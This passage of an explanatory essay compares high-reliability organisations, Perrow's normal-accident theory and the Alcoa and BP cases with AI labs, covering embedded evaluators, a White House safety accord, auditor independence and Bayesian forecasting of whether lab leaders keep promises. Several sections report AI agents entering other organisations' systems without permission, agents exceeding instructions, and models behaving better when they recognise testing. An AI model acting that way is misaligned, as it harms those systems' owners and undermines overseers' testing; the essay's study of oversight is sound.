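5. *Deference to expertise.* When things move fast, the decision goes to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. Even a very junior sailor on a carrier's deck can stop a landing.

These habits still need some support from leaders. If the *Carl Vinson*'s officers had punished the seaman for grounding their planes, the next person to lose a tool would probably have kept quiet.

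### The case for expecting accidents anyway

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that no organisation could make certain technologies safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he blamed this on two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. *Tight coupling* means that trouble spreads before anyone can step in.

His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the machinery had sent the signal to close. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency supply, which made some sense given what they could see.

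Perrow also argued that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. Complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control because there is no time to improvise. La Porte and Paula Consolini answered in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) that carrier crews and air traffic controllers manage both by following ranks and rulebooks on quiet days and passing authority to the people nearest the problem on busy ones.

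Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many close calls in the archives, even though no weapon had ever gone off by accident, a record that had seemed to clearly favour the Berkeley group. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons before an officer in a car stopped them on the runway.

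The alarm was itself a safety device, and Sagan thought adding safeguards could create new ways to fail. He also found that military organisations hid embarrassing errors or blamed junior staff, so they often learned the wrong lesson. He judged Perrow's theory the better guide. La Porte objected that his group had never claimed organisations could prevent every accident.

Researchers also award the label "high-reliability" after the fact. If 100 organisations each have a 2% chance of disaster every year, about 67 of them will have had none after 20 years, purely by luck. A visitor to those 67 would find plenty of admirable habits, but might find the same habits at the other 33. The Berkeley researchers had no comparison group of failures. One of their three hosts was Pacific Gas and Electric, which had a pipeline explosion in 2010 that killed eight people. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty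 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started. Its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which has federal inspectors on site, has had no serious accident. A company may therefore be reliable only in one operation under one set of inspectors, and a forecaster shouldn't assume that the rest of the company is as reliable.

### What leaders add

Statistical studies of ordinary workplaces do have comparison groups. *Workplace Safety* (2009), by Michael Christian, Jill Bradley, Craig Wallace and Michael Burke, combined 90 studies. A work group's safety climate had a correlation of −0.39 with its accidents and injuries, the strongest of any factor the paper examined. An individual worker's own impression of the climate had a correlation of only −0.14. Under the assumptions of the earlier hiring example, someone who chose whichever of two groups had the better climate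 would choose the safer one about 63% of the time.

Accidents also make people think less of their employer's commitment to safety, which explains some of this link. Jeremy Beus and colleagues reported in 2010 that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries.

Sharon Clarke's *Safety Leadership* (2013) combined studies of how leaders behave. Workers volunteered more for safety activities (a correlation of about 0.4) and followed the rules somewhat more (about 0.3) when their leaders inspired them and listened to them. Workers also followed the rules more when their leaders set clear standards and watched for mistakes. Clarke concluded that safety benefits most from combining the two styles.

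Most of the leaders in these studies were supervisors, whom workers see every day. A chief executive's influence has to pass through several layers of managers. Suppose the chief executive's priorities correlate at 0.4 with how supervisors lead, and supervisors' leadership correlates at 0.4 with what workers do. If the chief executive influences workers only through supervisors, the correlation between those priorities and workers' conduct would be only 0.16. But a chief executive can affect every supervisor in the company at once.

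An experiment by Dov Zohar, published in 2002, suggests how an organisation can become safer without changing its leaders. Researchers asked workers at a maintenance centre how often their supervisors talked to them about safety, and gave each supervisor a weekly score. The supervisors' managers also saw the scores and used them to make clear that safety came first. Supervisors talked about safety more and minor injuries fell, while a comparison group of supervisors did not change. The managers' temperaments presumably stayed the same, so changing what they measured and asked about was enough to make a difference.

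### Alcoa and BP

Paul O'Neill became chief executive of the aluminium company Alcoa in 1987 and told investors to judge him by its injury figures. Alcoa's rate of injuries causing lost workdays fell from 1.86 per 100 workers a year when he started to about 0.2 by 2000.

Tony Hayward took over BP in 2007, two years after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and promised to focus "like a laser" on safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and the well leaked oil for almost three months.

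Both men said that safety came first. What differed was how their companies treated money, authority and bad news.

| | Alcoa under O'Neill | BP under Hayward |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Managers were to fix hazards without waiting for a budget | The company cut costs by about $4 billion in 2009, and the well was late and over budget |
| Reporting lines | The head of a unit had to report each injury to O'Neill within 24 hours, with a plan to prevent another | Engineers answered to local managers who were also responsible for cost and schedule |
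| Bad news | O'Neill fired a senior executive for not reporting that fumes had made workers ill | The crew explained away a failed pressure test and did not consult engineers on shore |

The 24-hour rule accounted for much of Alcoa's safety improvement. According to Charles Duhigg's *The Power of Habit* (2012), unit heads could meet the deadline only if they heard about injuries immediately, so they had to set up fast channels of communication with the factory floor. Staff then used those channels to pass on other warnings and suggestions. Duhigg reports that in 2010, a decade after O'Neill left, 82% of Alcoa's sites lost no workdays to injury.

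Three days before the explosion, the leader of BP's well team wrote to his boss that after a reorganisation he no longer knew what he could and couldn't decide. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012) that BP's engineers needed a chain of command separate from the business units. BP's next chief executive, Bob Dudley, set up something similar, a safety division that reported to him and had staff inside the business units with authority to intervene.

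We shouldn't conclude too much from two cases that people retell because of how they ended. O'Neill was in charge for about 13 years and Hayward for three, and American workplaces in general were getting safer in O'Neill's time. We are also judging the two companies by different measures. BP's recorded injury rate was falling under Hayward, and on the day of the explosion managers were visiting the rig partly to praise its seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work, so a forecaster who judged BP by the statistic O'Neill favoured would have thought Hayward was keeping his promise.

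### How an AI lab differs from an aircraft carrier

Many of the conditions that helped the Berkeley group's organisations are missing at AI labs. The Navy had no commercial competitors, so an aircraft carrier's crew could take the time to search for a lost tool. In the 1980s, air traffic control was a government service and Pacific Gas and Electric was a regulated monopoly. An AI lab that stops to search for a problem may lose its lead. Its technology also changes so quickly that a routine written for a chatbot may not suit the team of agents it is building a year later.

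High-reliability organisations also learned much from earlier accidents. The US Navy and Marines destroyed 776 aircraft in 1954 alone, and many of their later safety routines came out of investigating such losses. AI labs had few small accidents to learn from until 2026. That year, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). From late August to mid-October, new cases of agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two.

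This experience could be useful if the labs notice the incidents and look for their causes. OpenAI may have missed earlier warnings because its monitoring had gaps until July. The incidents also mostly concern hacking, so they are little evidence of whether a lab could prevent its model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

By Roberts's test, an AI lab's clean record proves little at this stage. If an aircraft carrier has completed 10,000 landings without a disaster, we can be 95% confident that the chance of disaster is below about 0.03% per landing. If a lab has released 20 powerful models without a disaster, we can be equally confident only that the chance is below about 14% per release. A lab with a 14% risk per release would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 20. No AI lab can call itself highly reliable on this evidence, even if its habits look sensible.

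Perrow's theory seems to fit the labs better in some respects. Thousands of AI agents working together can affect one another in unexpected ways, and they can attack a computer system faster than a person can read the alert. But a lab can usually switch off its agents without causing a worse accident, which is harder to do with a reactor.

### The evaluators at Anthropic

Outsiders can supply some of what a competitive lab lacks, including people whose jobs don't depend on the next launch. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for hidden misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model is not enough. It points out that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face long before any final test. Some dangers arise while a lab uses a model internally, and many depend on the lab's monitoring and rules as much as on the model.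 A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

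The terms for METR are fairly generous, judging by Сизов's (2026) account in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six researchers have roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto a report, though it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may then tell readers whether it thinks the removals were justified.

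METR has already used its freedom to publish, releasing a report in November on Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, but because METR has the right to comment, readers can at least learn whether METR objected.

Anthropic compared METR's researchers to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But a bank can't expel its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could ask it to leave. Gyges (2026) made this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and added that METR had too few staff. METR has acknowledged the social ties to AI companies that sceptics object to. Its November criticism of Anthropic suggests that these ties have not silenced it, but Anthropic could still ask it to leave.

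### Narrower terms at OpenAI

In September Altman promised evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a limited task. For example, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has placed six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

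Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Under the published terms, OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides on any requests for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

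OpenAI also lets evaluators from Apollo speak freely only to employees it has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that they can ask to meet other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

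Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and OpenAI's choice of evaluators, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, at least for now. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment early in 2027, and whether they do will be a better test of the pledge.

One advantage of OpenAI's terms is that Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints there directly. Bad news can therefore bypass Altman and reach people who can halt a release, whereas BP's engineers had no comparable route.

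Limited access also makes a clean report less reassuring. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a lab has a serious hidden problem. If evaluators with full access would find it 80% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 17%. If evaluators with restricted access would find it only 30% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 41%.

### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The White House accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September has four layers. Companies should control and monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them independently, and have an independent board committee oversee it all.

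*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the companies have since agreed on. By 31 December 2026 each company should have its internal team, its auditor and a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Outsiders can check most of this quite easily. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

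Auditors may also be reluctant to displease a company that hires them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories in Gujarat, India, that chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. They found that these auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

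This suggests that the six companies could improve the accord cheaply by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. But few firms can audit AI, and a model's tendency to deceive is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney.

### A leader who wants the checks gone

O'Neill's routines outlasted him, but his successors had no obvious wish to end them. A check that survives an ordinary change of leader may still fail under a leader who finds it inconvenient.

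| Check | Who can end it | A quiet way to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | The chief executive | Deny it staff and computing power |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Redact more and answer questions slowly |
| Short pilots at OpenAI | OpenAI | Let them expire |
| Auditor under the accord | The company | Hire a gentler one next time |
| Board committee | Whoever elects the directors | Choose agreeable directors |
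| Government inspectors, as at nuclear plants | Legislators or the regulator | Lobby to cut their numbers |

The internal team is the most exposed to its leaders' decisions. OpenAI promised its team a fifth of its computing power, then broke the team up less than a year after creating it. The board committee's strength depends on who controls the company. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive has enough votes to replace the members of the committee that is supposed to check him. OpenAI's committee has stronger legal powers, but these may not be enough in practice, since the board had the power to dismiss Altman in 2023 and failed to make the dismissal last.

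Evaluators have some protection because people would notice if they left. If Anthropic expelled METR, Anthropic's staff, customers and rivals would ask why, so a new chief executive might put up with evaluators he would never have invited. A six-week pilot has less of this protection, since a leader who dislikes it can let it lapse. A long contract would be harder to end quietly if it renewed automatically and required whichever side ended it to explain why in public.

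Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The American nuclear industry has tried this with some success. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees describes its hardest case, the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The institute had complained for years about poor management there, but the company's leaders did little. In 1987 the federal regulator learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. The institute then told the board that the company's management was at fault, and within months the chief executive and the president had left.

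The other utilities had a strong reason to support the institute, because another meltdown could have put them all out of business. AI companies may be in a similar position, and under the accord they will meet regularly to agree on standards. But Peach Bottom's leaders ignored their peers until the regulator closed the plant, and the accord gives nobody the power to close a lab.

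## How much should evidence about a leader change a forecast?

Voluntary promises still govern much of what AI labs do, so outsiders have to estimate whether a lab will keep them. *Bayes' rule*, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a new piece of evidence should change such an estimate:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 75% chance means odds of 3. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

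### A promise that is expensive to keep

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a lab a 50% chance of keeping a demanding commitment, and assumes that the lab will keep it if its leader is sincere and break it if he isn't. The leader then announces that safety comes first. If every rival makes the same announcement, sincere and insincere leaders are equally likely to make it, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 50%.

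Suppose the leader withholds a finished model that customers want, and that a sincere leader is three times as likely to do this as an insincere one. The odds that the leader is sincere then rise from 1 to 3, which raises the chance from 50% to 75%.

A leader's failure to act is also evidence. If 60% of sincere leaders and 20% of insincere ones would have withheld the model, then 40% and 80%, respectively, would have released it. A release therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which lowers the chance that the leader is sincere from 50% to 33%.

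These figures overstate how well sincerity predicts whether a leader will keep a promise, because a sincere leader may lack the power to keep it and an insincere one may find it convenient to do so. Suppose sincere leaders keep such commitments 80% of the time and the others 20%. The chance that the commitment will be kept still starts at 50%, but the same sacrifice now raises it only to 65%.

Two costly acts, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, together multiply the odds by 9 only if they are independent evidence. If a leader delayed two models because of the same security scare, the second delay adds little. Similarly, a second former colleague's complaint about a leader adds little if the two colleagues discussed the leader with each other before complaining.

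### A disaster that rarely happens

Evidence about character has less effect on the probability of a rare event. Assume that 1% of chief executives who use an average amount of selfish language run companies that commit fraud. In the fraud study by Pichler, Chu and Nadkarni, the odds of fraud were 2.06 times as high when the chief executive used one standard deviation more of this language. That would raise the odds from 1/99 to 2.06/99, and the probability from 1% to about 2%.

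Of 1,000 leaders with the higher score, about 20 would run fraudulent companies, so anyone who treated the score as proof of guilt would be wrong about 98% of the time. To make fraud more likely than not, the evidence would have to multiply the initial odds by more than 99, and no measure of character comes close.

Doubling a small risk can matter a great deal if the potential harm is very large. Raising the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 2% adds $10 billion to the expected loss, enough to pay for many inspectors. Inspecting a lab more closely may therefore be sensible even if it would be unfair to call its leader dangerous on this evidence.

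Whether the leader's score should change a decision depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a precaution halves the risk and costs $700 million. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the precaution saves about $500 million on average at the lab with a 1% risk and $1 billion at the lab with a 2% risk, so it is worth buying only at the second. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the precaution saves at least $5 billion on average at either lab. The case for basic precautions therefore depends less on who is in charge as the possible disaster gets worse.

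### How often companies keep their promises to governments

A forecaster needs a starting figure, and the best source is how AI companies acted on earlier promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight promises to the White House in 2023 or 2024, including to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect the models' weights from theft. The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had done what it said.

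| Company | Items met |
|---|---:|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% each |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was about 53%, but it measures what companies disclosed. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the promise to guard their model weights, and a company that guarded them well but published nothing about it would also score zero. Other scores were too high. Companies that don't generate images or sound got full marks for watermarking them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, but that evidence dates from before Reuters exposed its chatbot guidelines.

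The scoring also involved a lot of judgment. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them. If they had scored at random, they would have agreed on about half.

Sam Altman's OpenAI beat Dario Amodei's Anthropic by one item out of 30, so the study doesn't support the idea that the leader with the better reputation keeps more promises. Scores differed most clearly by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged about 40%. Large AI developers have more staff to write safety documents, and the Forum publishes advice on how to write them.

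At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. The frameworks were due by 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that month that ten of the 16 had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−.

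More companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows that 12 signatories have published frameworks, six have not, and two, IBM and Samsung, have published something narrower. The success rate is 12 in 20 if any framework counts whenever it appeared, but 6 in 16 if the original signatories are judged strictly and held to the deadline. The strict count excludes Meta, which published a framework on time but was still among the ten companies that the Midas Project said fell short.

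### Promises that are vague or get weaker

A vague safety framework commits a company to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, and left it unclear who would decide. A lab could comply fully with such a framework and still do very little, so a high compliance rate would not be reassuring.

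Companies also rewrite their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions of safety frameworks and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies' accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the important changes on a strict standard and 30% on a lenient one. On the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened commitments and 52% of those that strengthened them.

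These figures probably overstate weakening somewhat, because Zhu counted changes that went both ways as weakenings. An AI model did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. The differences between companies are easier to verify. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision of its main policy since version 2.2, whereas xAI published no account of any of its four revisions in the study.

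### Grades for the labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including their tests, safeguards, governance, lobbying and record of harm. The institute published the results in July, using evidence gathered up to 3 June, so they miss the pauses and escapes that followed. For the five labs here, the results were as follows:

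| Lab | July 2025 grade | July 2026 grade | 2026 score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

The labs' 2025 grades predicted their 2026 order well. In nine of the ten possible pairs, one lab had the higher grade in 2025 (Meta and xAI tied), and in all nine the same lab ranked higher in 2026. The leaders' own warnings about AI would have predicted the 2026 order no better than guessing.

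Some of that stability comes from the method, because the panel and the indicators changed little between editions. The institute also gives companies credit for answering its survey, and xAI didn't answer this time.

A company's conduct can change a lot under the same leader. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored six companies on openness in each of three editions. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place to fifth and sixth, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second. Mark Zuckerberg, Altman and Amodei ran these companies throughout, apart from the five days Altman was out of the job, so a fixed difference in character can't explain the reversal.

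The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger line. A simple way to estimate a base rate from none out of four is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives such a pledge a one in six chance of surviving, or odds of 1/5. Evidence of a leader's sincerity with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the odds for a fifth pledge to 3/5, or about 38%, so a forecaster should still bet against it.

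The four labs watched one another and faced the same race, so they are not really four separate cases. Whether a pledge survives is also different from what the lab eventually does, as Anthropic's delay in November showed.

### Which evidence separates one leader from another

Nobody has measured likelihood ratios for the heads of AI labs, so any ranking of the evidence rests on reasoning and on studies of other people. Still, some kinds of evidence clearly deserve more weight than others.

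Forecasters should give the most weight to conduct under similar pressure, because it most resembles what they want to predict. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand, and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon a day later. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison, but the two labs' positions differed because OpenAI had already seen the government threaten Anthropic.

Pressure can also be so strong that sincere and insincere leaders act almost alike. Suppose 90% of sincere leaders and all insincere ones would weaken a promise to pause once their rivals raced ahead. Seeing a leader weaken the promise then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which lowers a 50% estimate of his sincerity only to 47%. The retreat is much stronger evidence that promises of this kind fail under pressure than that the leader was insincere.

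The next kind of evidence is a leader giving up control. A leader who expects to cut corners has good reason not to let anyone else stop a launch or publish an embarrassing report. Giving up control also restrains a bad leader, so it remains useful even if the forecaster has misjudged the leader. But it matters who receives the control, because giving board seats to investors in return for money may increase the pressure to hurry. Anthropic's agreement that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval is better evidence. So is the power of the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee to halt a release, although state officials helped shape OpenAI's new structure.

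This evidence is limited because formal controls on a leader may not work in practice, as OpenAI's board discovered when it dismissed Altman. The leader may also keep the power to override these controls. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to overrule the company's internal safety advisers, and it could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted.

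How a leader treats dissenters is probably the third-best guide. It affects whether the leader will hear about the next problem, and it shows in many small decisions that aren't made for public show. The restrictive severance agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore informative. Corrections are weaker evidence when they follow exposure. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) noted that it did so only after press reports about its restrictions on former staff. A year later, the institute criticised Meta for enforcing a restrictive severance agreement against a critic.

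A lack of public complaints may mean that employees are content or that they are afraid to speak. Suppose two labs each have ten unhappy employees. Five speak publicly at the lab that tolerates criticism, but only one does at the lab that punishes it. An outsider who counted complaints would wrongly prefer the lab that punishes criticism. The agreements employees had to sign and the treatment of those who objected are better evidence.

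A comparison of private words with public ones tests candour directly. METR made one with the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report.

This kind of evidence ranks fourth because outsiders see little of it, and someone has usually chosen what they see. Private messages tend to come out through leaks and lawsuits, released by people who want to win. A leader whose messages came out at trial will look worse than an equally honest leader whose messages stayed private.

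A leader's public declarations should change a forecast least. The Future of Life Institute judged stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's then chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had all said by June that they could support a pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time. These statements are too similar to help a forecaster distinguish between the three leaders.

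A precise declaration is still useful because it lets outsiders check the lab's conduct later. They should save a copy, since Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a framework with different text but kept the same web address or version label.

### Five leaders and no comparison group

Forecasting from character is hard mainly because there are only about five leaders to learn from. Suppose someone judges two of the leaders cautious and two of the five labs' safety records good. There are ten ways to pick two from five, so the cautious leaders would run the labs with good records one time in ten by luck alone. A commentator who tried seven unrelated traits this way would have about an even chance of finding at least one perfect match.

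If the true correlation between leaders' character and their labs' safety conduct is 0.27, a researcher would need about 105 leaders for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation. With only five leaders, the observed correlation would have to be above about 0.88 to be significant. A researcher can therefore use the labs' records to reject a simple theory, as Musk's record does for the theory that worried leaders run careful labs, but there are too few records to confirm a subtler one.

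There is also no comparison group, because nobody can run OpenAI again with a different chief executive. Google DeepMind changed leaders in August 2026 and then released four models in seven weeks, but its rivals were moving quickly too, so the change may not explain the pace. All five leaders chose to build frontier AI. People who thought this too dangerous mostly aren't running labs, so the five may be more alike than their reputations suggest.

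Journalists tend to cover broken promises more than kept ones, which makes leaders look worse in the available reports. Companies also tend to announce stronger commitments more openly than weaker ones, which makes leaders look better. We have no reason to expect these biases to cancel out, and their sizes probably differ between famous and obscure leaders.

Hindsight bias is harder to correct because people rarely notice it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told the outcome judged it to have been more likely than those who were not told. Similarly, someone who knows that OpenAI's safety team never got its computing power will find warnings in Altman's earlier remarks that few people saw at the time.

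The best protection is to write forecasts down before the outcome is known. Someone who trusts Amodei more than Musk could record now how likely they think each company is to hire an outside auditor by the White House's 31 December deadline. If all the companies meet it, the result won't distinguish between the two men, so it would help to add a harder question, such as which company will let its auditor publish a critical report.
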